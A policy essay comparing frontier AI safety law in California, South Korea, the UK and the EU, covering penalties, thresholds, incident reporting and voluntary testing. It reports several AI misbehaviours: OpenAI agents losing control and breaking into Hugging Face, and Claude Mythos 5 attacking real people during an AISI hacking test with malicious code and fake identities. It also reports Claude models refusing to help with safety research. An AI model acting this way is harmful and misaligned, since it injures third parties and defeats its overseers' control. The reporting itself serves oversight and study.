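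The fourth step is what the law requires. The first two are harder because they depend on what OpenAI's own wording means, and OpenAI's position was that it did not require the measures in this case. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That is good advice, but SB 53 does not clearly require it. An attorney general would have to persuade a court that the framework's text on the day of release required more than OpenAI had done.

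The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". No penalty had been made public by early December. Fortune estimated that penalties could total millions of dollars, depending on the violation's severity and duration, but the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, however long it lasts.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's most important action so far seems to rest on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

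The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. Mission Local reported that Cal OES considered the break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold, which makes the omission understandable. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, and a violation of SB 53 might count as one.

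The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight, knowing they were dangerous, and gave the public misleading assurances about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

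Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the AI Office found that a provider had responded this way, the Commission could fine the provider for that alone.

The state is seeking court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. That rate is one four-hundredth of SB 53's maximum, but the total could be far larger or far smaller, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum for both defendants together would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it instead counted every person who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. A judge would be unlikely to impose that much, but the possibility gives OpenAI a strong reason to settle.

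Others have used similar laws. Alabama, which has no frontier AI statute, opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It had earlier joined a coalition of states demanding that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the breach. In November, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They could not have sought penalties under SB 53, because only California's Attorney General can.

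### Are the state fines too small to deter?

SB 53's maximum penalty is small for a large company, as critics say. A company with annual turnover of €20 billion takes in €1 million about every 26 minutes. If a new model would earn it €50 million a week, skipping a promised test to release the model two weeks early would bring forward €100 million, while the penalty for one violation would be at most $1 million. The company might also expect not to be caught. When the bill became law, Winshell (2025) argued in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying had weakened it and removed its liability provisions.

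One counterargument is that companies care about their reputations as well as fines. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Embarrassment can matter to a company that wants customers, staff and investors to trust it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had opposed. According to an August article in Fortune (2026), it also paused some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model, until it had better security controls. No state had fined OpenAI when it took these steps. But asking for a stricter law requires little of a company, and the pause came after Astra had reached one of OpenAI's own danger thresholds, so public pressure may not have been the main reason.

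Litigation is a more serious threat. A court order could stop a company from running certain experiments, which would cost it far more than $1 million, and having to surrender profits would remove the gain from breaking the law. SB 53 can help plaintiffs even in lawsuits brought under other laws, because they can compare a developer's published framework with what the company did.

However, the lawsuits and bad publicity of 2026 followed a break-in that the victim discovered and announced. Most violations of SB 53 would be much less visible. If a developer quietly skipped a test and nothing went wrong, there would be no victim to complain and no press coverage, and a public nuisance claim would be very weak. The statutory fine is the main deterrent to such violations, and it is too small to deter the companies it covers.

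The EU's fines are large enough, but the Commission has to be able and willing to impose them. It has few specialist staff, and The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Even so, a 1% chance of a €600 million fine costs a company €6 million on average, which is more than California's maximum for a single violation, even if the state is certain to prove it. The states could bring their penalties closer to the EU's by setting the maximum as a percentage of revenue, which developers already have to calculate to find out whether the $500 million threshold applies to them.

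## South Korea's safety duties for high-compute models

South Korea imposes safety duties much like the EU's on developers of very large models, but its maximum fine is a small fraction of California's. The duties are in Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. An enforcement decree sets out which models the article covers. The president signed the decree only one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

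Officials called these duties a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). South Korea may well have been the first country to adopt such duties, but the EU's had applied since August 2025 and SB 53 had been in force for three weeks.

### Three conditions for coverage

Article 32 covers an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out:

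- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
- it uses cutting-edge AI technology
- it is likely to have widespread and significant effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

Some summaries call these systems "high-performance AI" and others call them "large-scale AI". The government considered foreign rules, including the American threshold of 10^26, when it chose the compute threshold. Of the two hypothetical models discussed earlier, Model A (3.6 × 10^25) falls outside Article 32, and Model B (1.2 × 10^26) falls within it if it also meets the other two conditions.

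The ministry does not appear to have named any model that meets all three conditions. Jie reported that only a very limited set of advanced models would meet them. The three models that Epoch AI counted above 10^26 operations all date from before August 2025, so their developers could argue that they are no longer cutting-edge. Newer flagship models would more easily count as cutting-edge, and at least one probably meets all three conditions, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

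The cutting-edge condition is questionable because a developer might have a case for dropping safety work on a model once a competitor releases a better one, even though the model is no safer than before.

### Counting compute and changing a model

Article 32 leaves the details of compliance to a ministerial notice, which would be binding. The ministry had a draft in August 2026. BSA, a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, describes and criticises the draft in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026).

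The draft counts all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a developer leave out computing that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance. A company that changes somebody else's model so substantially that the model becomes covered takes on all the duties. BSA points out that the draft does not define "substantial" change or "substantial" contribution.

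Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.01 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, although the second company did only about 2% of the computing. If its change counted as substantial, the second company would have to assess risks from the model's whole life cycle, including training it did not carry out and knows little about. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32. BSA's proposal to limit the second company's duties to risks from its own changes would be fairer to that company, but nobody would then have to assess the original training. A better rule would also require the original developer to share what it knows.

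The ministry's existing non-binding guidelines give examples of substantial changes. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, these include retraining at least a third of a model's parameters, fine-tuning that alters its risks, and building it into a high-impact system. The EU's one-third rule measures compute, so a company could make a substantial change under the Korean guidelines with far less compute than the EU rule requires. For example, the medical software firm that slightly adjusts Model B would probably have no systemic-risk duties in the EU, but it could have duties in Korea because medical devices are one of the Act's high-impact areas.

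### The safety duties step by step

The Act itself states the duties to manage risks, respond to incidents and report to the ministry only in general terms. Eichen's account of the guidelines shows what the ministry expects at each stage:

1. **Identification.** The developer looks for systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse. It draws on research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its flaws.
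2. **Assessment.** A group with varied expertise, independent of the development, business and marketing teams, considers how severe, likely, frequent and manageable each risk is. The developer documents the results and updates them every quarter.
3. **Mitigation.** The developer ranks the risks and plans safeguards for each. More serious risks need approval at a higher level. It then repeats the assessment to check that the safeguards worked.
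4. **Preparation for incidents.** The developer defines what counts as a safety incident, monitors for incidents and early warning signs, appoints a dedicated response team and trains the staff involved.
5. **Submission.** The developer sends the ministry documentation of its risk management and incident response within three months of determining that the system is covered. It has one month to report a change that increases risk, or a newly discovered risk.

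The ministry may therefore receive the documents after the public has started using the model, whereas a signatory to the EU Code must send its model report before release. None of these steps requires the ministry's approval.

The developer must report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its initial response within seven days, and report the outcome within 15 days. Under the draft notice, the seven-day and 15-day periods run from the first report. If a developer learned of an incident on 1 March and reported it on 2 March, the other reports would be due by 9 and 17 March. The final report must cover the cause, the damage, the removal of any remaining danger and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

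BSA objects that these deadlines are too short and out of line with foreign ones. It compares them with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but the EU Code would have supported its case better, because it gives signatories more time for both the first and the final report. Fifteen days is very little time to find the root cause of a complicated failure. A 24-hour first report is easier to defend if it can be brief.

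### Which incidents count

The draft notice defines risk as the possibility of harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, combined with how severe that harm could be. An incident occurs when something such as an AI failure causes such harm or seriously endangers public safety.

BSA argues that this is far too vague, because the fundamental rights in South Korea's constitution include equality, privacy, free expression and property. A chatbot's false statement about somebody might count as a reportable incident. BSA also warns that developers could assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. It wants the ministry to limit reports to specific harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage, and to have the reporting period begin only when the company confirms that an incident occurred.

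The complaint about vagueness is fair, but BSA's remedy would recreate the gap in California's law. The guidelines give loss of control as an example of a safety incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could be reportable in Korea if a covered model were responsible and the Act applied to it. It probably would not be reportable under BSA's definition, because nobody died and the financial damage was limited. BSA filed its comments on 24 August 2026, three days after OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to such incidents. BSA does not speak for each of its members on every point, so the ministry could reasonably ask OpenAI which position it holds.

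### High-impact AI and labelling

The Act's duties for "high-impact" AI depend on how a company uses a system, not on its training compute. As translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the definition covers systems that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loans and school assessment. Eichen explains that in many areas, a system generally does not qualify if a person with real authority reviews its output and makes the final decision.

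Both the developer of a high-impact system and the company that offers it to users must manage its risks, plan how to explain its outputs, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep records. According to Shin & Kim, they must also publish the main elements of these measures, except for trade secrets. Article 32 does not require publication, so a lender that screens applicants with a small model may have to disclose more about its risk management than the developer of one of the world's largest models. A system can be both high-impact and high-compute, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes, and then both sets of duties apply.

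Companies that offer AI products or services to users must tell them in advance if a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. An invisible watermark can be enough for ordinary output if users also receive a notice, but a deepfake needs a label that people can recognise. For most companies, these notice and labelling duties matter more than the safety duties, because few will ever train a model with 10^26 operations.

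### Foreign companies and the domestic representative

The Act covers foreign companies whose AI may affect users in South Korea. One without an address or office there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of these tests, which International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, converts into dollars:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
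- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order may also need a domestic representative. The representative submits the Article 32 results to the ministry and helps with the duties for high-impact AI.

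The safety duties apply regardless of these figures. A start-up with $20 million of revenue, all from AI services, would have the same Article 32 duties for Model B as Google would, and would also need a representative if it had no Korean office. In this respect the Act resembles the EU's rules more than the state laws.

### Orders, fines and the grace period

The ministry can demand information, carry out inspections and order a company to stop or correct a violation. Fines can reach 30 million won, or about $20,000 at the exchange rate above. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order.

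Failing to assess a model's risks does not lead directly to a fine. The ministry would apparently have to order the developer to comply first, and could fine it only if it refused. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) describes the same sequence for high-impact AI. A developer could therefore be fined sooner for failing to tell users that its chatbot is AI than for never testing the underlying model for danger.

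The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least one year, so ordinary enforcement will begin no earlier than 22 January 2027. Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue corrective orders in the meantime. Shin & Kim say the grace period covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, except in very serious cases such as loss of life or human rights violations. Both accounts can be correct if the ministry has kept its legal powers but decided not to use them in ordinary cases.

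In October 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) described the Act's first year as still focused on guidance rather than punishment. No fine under the Act appears to have become public by early December.

### Korea beside the EU and California

| | EU | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | At least 10^26 FLOP, cutting-edge technology and likely widespread effects |
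| Definition of risk | Broad, including health, safety and fundamental rights | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | Broad, including life, safety and fundamental rights |
| Publication | Summaries, only where necessary | Safety framework and transparency reports | None under Article 32 |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | 30 million won, apparently only after the developer disobeys an order |

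South Korea's safety duties for high-compute models combine an American compute threshold with a European concept of risk. The public learns less than it does in California because companies submit their documents only to the ministry.

OpenAI, for example, has signed the EU Code and is a large developer in California. If one of its models met the Korean conditions, it would have to send documentation to a third authority and, if it followed the guidelines, update its assessments every quarter. It would have to report any safety incident within 24 hours, a deadline that California sets only for imminent dangers. It would also need a representative in South Korea if it had no office there, and ChatGPT would need notices and labels for Korean users. These duties would not require OpenAI to make a model safer than the EU already does, and the fine would give it almost no additional reason to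 comply.

### Is the law too light?

Some critics consider the law too weak, while others object to its compute threshold. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, by Min, criticizes the draft decree as too weak. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* reports complaints about delayed penalties and a narrow definition of high-impact AI. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that the government should remove the compute threshold because compute does not reliably predict risk.

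ITIF is right that compute is a rough measure, but removing the threshold would not necessarily make the law less burdensome. If the other two conditions remained, more models might qualify, and developers would find it harder to know in advance whether theirs did. The claim that the threshold applies to nobody is probably wrong, but it is hard to disprove while neither the ministry nor the developers say which models are covered. A published list, like the one the EU requires, would easily settle the question.

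The government describes its approach as "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The ministry wants to avoid confusion and give companies time to prepare, which is sensible for a new law that also aims to promote the domestic industry. That is a reason to delay fines, but not to keep them tiny once companies have had time to prepare. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $20,000 about every 30 seconds. A formal order might still embarrass it, but a developer willing to ignore the embarrassment could treat the fine as a trivial expense.

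The 2026 amendments did not address this problem. Those that took effect on 21 July cover public bodies' use of AI products and support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), which also reports industry complaints that the criteria for high-impact AI are unclear. Larger changes could come from a working group that the ministry set up in March to review the Act. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether 10^26 is still the right threshold, whether Article 32 should apply to models or to finished systems, and who should bear the duties. It has asked the ministry to postpone the binding notice until the group has finished. That would save companies from preparing for rules that might soon change, but it could leave the non-binding guidelines as the only detailed instructions when the grace period ends.

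## The United Kingdom's voluntary testing

A developer can refuse to let the United Kingdom test its models without risking even the tiny fine that South Korea can impose for ignoring its safety duties. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which carries out the UK tests, has more than a hundred technical specialists but no regulatory powers.

### How testing by agreement works

AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. In May, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. "Engaged" could mean less than a full test. AISI's published work is most detailed on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

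A test before release usually has these steps:

1. The developer gives AISI access to the model, often as a snapshot, which is a version saved before release.
2. AISI tests the model, sometimes with the developer's safety filters switched off so that testers can see what the model itself can do.
3. AISI tells the developer what it found and may suggest better safeguards.
4. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.
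5. AISI may publish its findings, and the developer may describe them in its system card.

Some of the tests measure dangerous abilities. To test hacking ability, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to find a protected piece of data. In other tests, AISI looks for ways around a model's safeguards. Newer tests examine alignment, which is whether a model reliably acts as its developer and users intend. AISI considers alignment tests much harder than tests of ability because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave when given the chance, not only whether it could.

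*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. But AISI cannot make a company fix them or delay a launch, and no British law on frontier AI requires anyone to disclose them publicly.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests

Anthropic gave AISI a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before releasing the model in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers made the model a coding assistant in a simulated AI company and gave it safety research to see whether it would sabotage the work. A model might, for example, quietly weaken a program that checks its successor for dangerous behaviour.

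Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. However, the Opus 4.5 snapshot and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to help with the research. Refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher notices it immediately. It still matters to a company that relies on its own models for safety work, and it is useful to discover before release.

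The absence of confirmed sabotage is moderately reassuring, but the scenarios were simulations, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in a real company. Anthropic could have released the model regardless of what AISI found. The full technical report came out in April 2026, more than four months after the model's release. Signatories to the EU Code must send the AI Office a model report before a model reaches the market, while Britain sets no deadline for publishing or filing test results.

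### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, one of AISI's hacking tests became a security incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the models internet access and disabled the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with them. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

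| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would have about a 77% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

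In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI said that faulty instructions in some runs led the model to believe it could not solve the task by permitted means, although the model also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI also said that nobody had told the model to stay off the internet or avoid deceiving people, and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. It had some warning, because the activity began four days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during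 a hacking test.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it is introducing tighter network controls and monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test. It published its account of the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it. The reporting duties in the AI Act and the state laws apply to providers and developers, so a government tester in AISI's position would not have had to report the incident under them.

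Anthropic first responded that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 23 October, Anthropic published an assessment of what the unauthorised actions revealed about the model's alignment.

On the same day, AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results.

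These findings make it harder to excuse the model on the grounds that it sincerely believed nobody was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That advice also applies to tests like the one on Opus 4.5, because they take place entirely in simulations.

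### What Britain lacks and what it has

In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include no legal powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. The table compares the UK with the EU and the three American states.

| Question | United Kingdom | EU | State laws |
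|---|---|---|---|
| Which models does the regime cover? | Those whose developers agree to a test | General-purpose models above a compute threshold, or designated ones | Models above a higher compute threshold |
| Do government testers get access before release? | Yes, by agreement | Not routinely | No |
| Must developers publish or report anything? | No | Reports to the AI Office; limited publication | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports |
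| What is the penalty for refusing to comply? | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation by a large developer |
| Are there special rules for AI whistleblowers? | No | Yes, through the directive and the reporting tool | Yes in California and Illinois |

The committee lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of the ten gaps it identified. Britain's general employment law protects workers who report certain dangers to health or safety, but it does not require developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, as California's law does.

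Britain's advantage is that government staff can examine a model themselves before its public release. Under the EU Code, developers bring in independent external evaluators to do similar work. The Illinois auditor does not have to test the model.

### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving Mythos 5.1 to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions and was available only to vetted users, while anyone could use Fable 5.1.

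The omission was serious because Anthropic judged the new model's hacking abilities to be the strongest of any model it had released. The system card cites outside testing by METR, so the model did receive some external scrutiny. AISI's staff could presumably have used Fable 5.1 as ordinary customers, but its filters would have blocked much of what they most needed to test.

An explanation emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also affected Claude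 Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September.

The security argument has some merit, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is dangerous until someone fixes them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so Britain has the same reason to want early access.

The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted nearly six weeks. The reversal permits developers to share their models with AISI but does not oblige them to.

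The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models before release by agreement with developers, and no federal statute requires them to take part. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) names the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner, which is apparently the same body under a new name. The American companies therefore work with two government testers, and in September at least one company seems to have put the US government's wishes first.

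### The position on a UK bill

British politicians have worried for years about AISI's access to models. Before the 2024 general election, a Commons committee heard suggestions that developers were not giving the institute their models before release. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that refused, according to Tech Monitor.

The next government promised more, committing to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But in November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. No frontier AI bill appears to have reached Parliament by early December.

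The government has kept open the possibility of legislation. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But the plans reported the next day in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) involved only "tweaks to legislation", along with new arrangements for responding to incidents. AISI said on the day of the speech that it wants to help developers agree on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, and that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

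One obstacle seems to be disagreement within the government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The Commons committee recommends several measures together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, so a response is due around January 2027.

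### Better knowledge, but only by consent

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it can uncover things that filings cannot. A safety framework or model report covers what the developer chose to measure and how it interpreted the results. AISI's staff can choose their own tests, remove the filters and follow up anything strange. The July incident was partly AISI's fault, but it revealed behaviour that AISI had not expected and that a regulator was unlikely to find by reading documents. AISI could then replay the scenario with several models to investigate the cause.

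Companies may also be more open with a tester that cannot fine them. AISI worked with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment, while the EU spent months asking for access. This comparison makes the British approach look slightly better than it should, because the Commission could not yet fine a company for refusing.

In his speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors because earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. He is right that expertise matters as much as legislation, and AISI has the expertise. But the factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has no comparable right of access.

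The argument against relying on consent is that AISI can lose access when it most needs it. A company with an alarming new model has more to fear from an independent test than one with a harmless model, and it can refuse without giving a reason. The events of September showed that a foreign government can also interrupt the tests. An institute that depends on goodwill also has a reason to soften its public criticism. AISI has shown little sign of this so far. Its August report named both companies' models and described Mythos 5's conduct in detail.

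A statute would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of offering a frontier model in Britain, but if the US government objected, an American company might delay its British release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. AISI can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them, but by then it is too late to influence the release.

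Even so, a legal right of access would be useful, because companies could no longer refuse without consequences. Parliament could give a separate regulator the power to demand access and impose penalties, leaving AISI to do the testing. That would preserve some of the trust that makes companies candid with AISI's staff.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access. It could support British companies that evaluate AI, develop its free testing software Inspect into an industry standard, and do more research on how to verify and trace what AI agents do. This work would keep AISI useful if developers stopped cooperating, but the government would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

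## How far the American laws borrowed from the EU Code

Britain still has no frontier AI statute, whereas California enacted one within three months of the EU Code's publication. The Californian law and the Code have so much in common that it is natural to suspect copying. The argument would run as follows:

1. The EU Code came out in July 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September.
2. Both require safety frameworks, danger thresholds and incident reports.
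3. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration" from the EU AI Act, among other sources.
4. New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California.
5. All three states therefore got their rules from the EU Code.

The first four statements are true, but the conclusion does not follow. Most of SB 53's main provisions were published before the final Code, and their wording usually comes from American sources. Europe had some influence, mainly through the AI Act and an early draft of it.

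### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order uses a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| February 2024 | Senator Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies make safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes a group of experts |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the first RAISE Act; the experts publish the California Report on Frontier AI Policy |
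| 8 July 2025 | Wiener's amendments to SB 53 add safety frameworks and incident reports |
| 10 July 2025 | The final EU Code appears |
| 5 September 2025 | Further amendments narrow SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| March 2026 | Hochul signs New York's rewritten text |
| July 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315 |

Biden's order referred to computing power greater than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 repeats the phrase exactly. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations. According to CSIS, the order became a benchmark for the Europeans negotiating the AI Act, so some of the earliest influence went from the United States to the EU.

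*The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes SB 1047 as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models, required developers to be able to shut their models down, and made cloud companies check on customers who might be training a frontier model. It responded largely to domestic concerns. The California State Assembly's analysis cited an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees complained that companies had "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks. Experts told CSIS that even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

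In his veto message, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. The group he convened included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their California Report recommended more transparency, incident reporting, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but did not endorse any bill.

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May 2025. Amendments on 8 July turned it into a frontier safety bill, two days before the final EU Code came out. The final Code therefore cannot have been the source of the July text, though Wiener's staff could have borrowed from earlier drafts, which had been public since November 2024.

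### The framework's contents

SB 53's definition of a framework begins with the words "documented technical and organizational protocols". SB 1047 had used the same words to define its "safety and security protocol", a name that the July version of SB 53 kept. The September amendments changed it to "frontier AI framework". The new name is closer to the EU Code's "Safety and Security Framework", but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already used "framework" in the names of their safety policies.

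The requirement to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities is a better candidate for European influence. The Code requires something similar, and the bill's author agreed to the requirement around 16 July, six days after the Code appeared. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave a different reason for it in its July analysis, concluding from two examples in the California Report that companies already relied on such thresholds. The analysis quoted Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

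Other topics also have documented sources. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, wrote in a letter that the items on internal use and cybersecurity "directly mirror" the California Report. The group traced other items to the Stanford Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the letter.

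California's drafters did not add internal governance and the use of national and international standards to the list until September. They might have taken the governance topic from the EU Code, which has extensive rules on it, but they could equally have taken it from the Seoul commitments, in which companies had promised to develop internal governance arrangements and assign responsibilities. The SB 53 clause is too short to show which source they used.

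The state laws contain none of the EU Code's most distinctive details, such as a hypothetical team of attackers with €1 million, a period of 20 business days for a test, or a required forecast of when a model will reach the next danger level. This is only moderate evidence against borrowing, because a drafter who borrowed from the Code but wanted a light law would have removed such details.

### Risk from internal use

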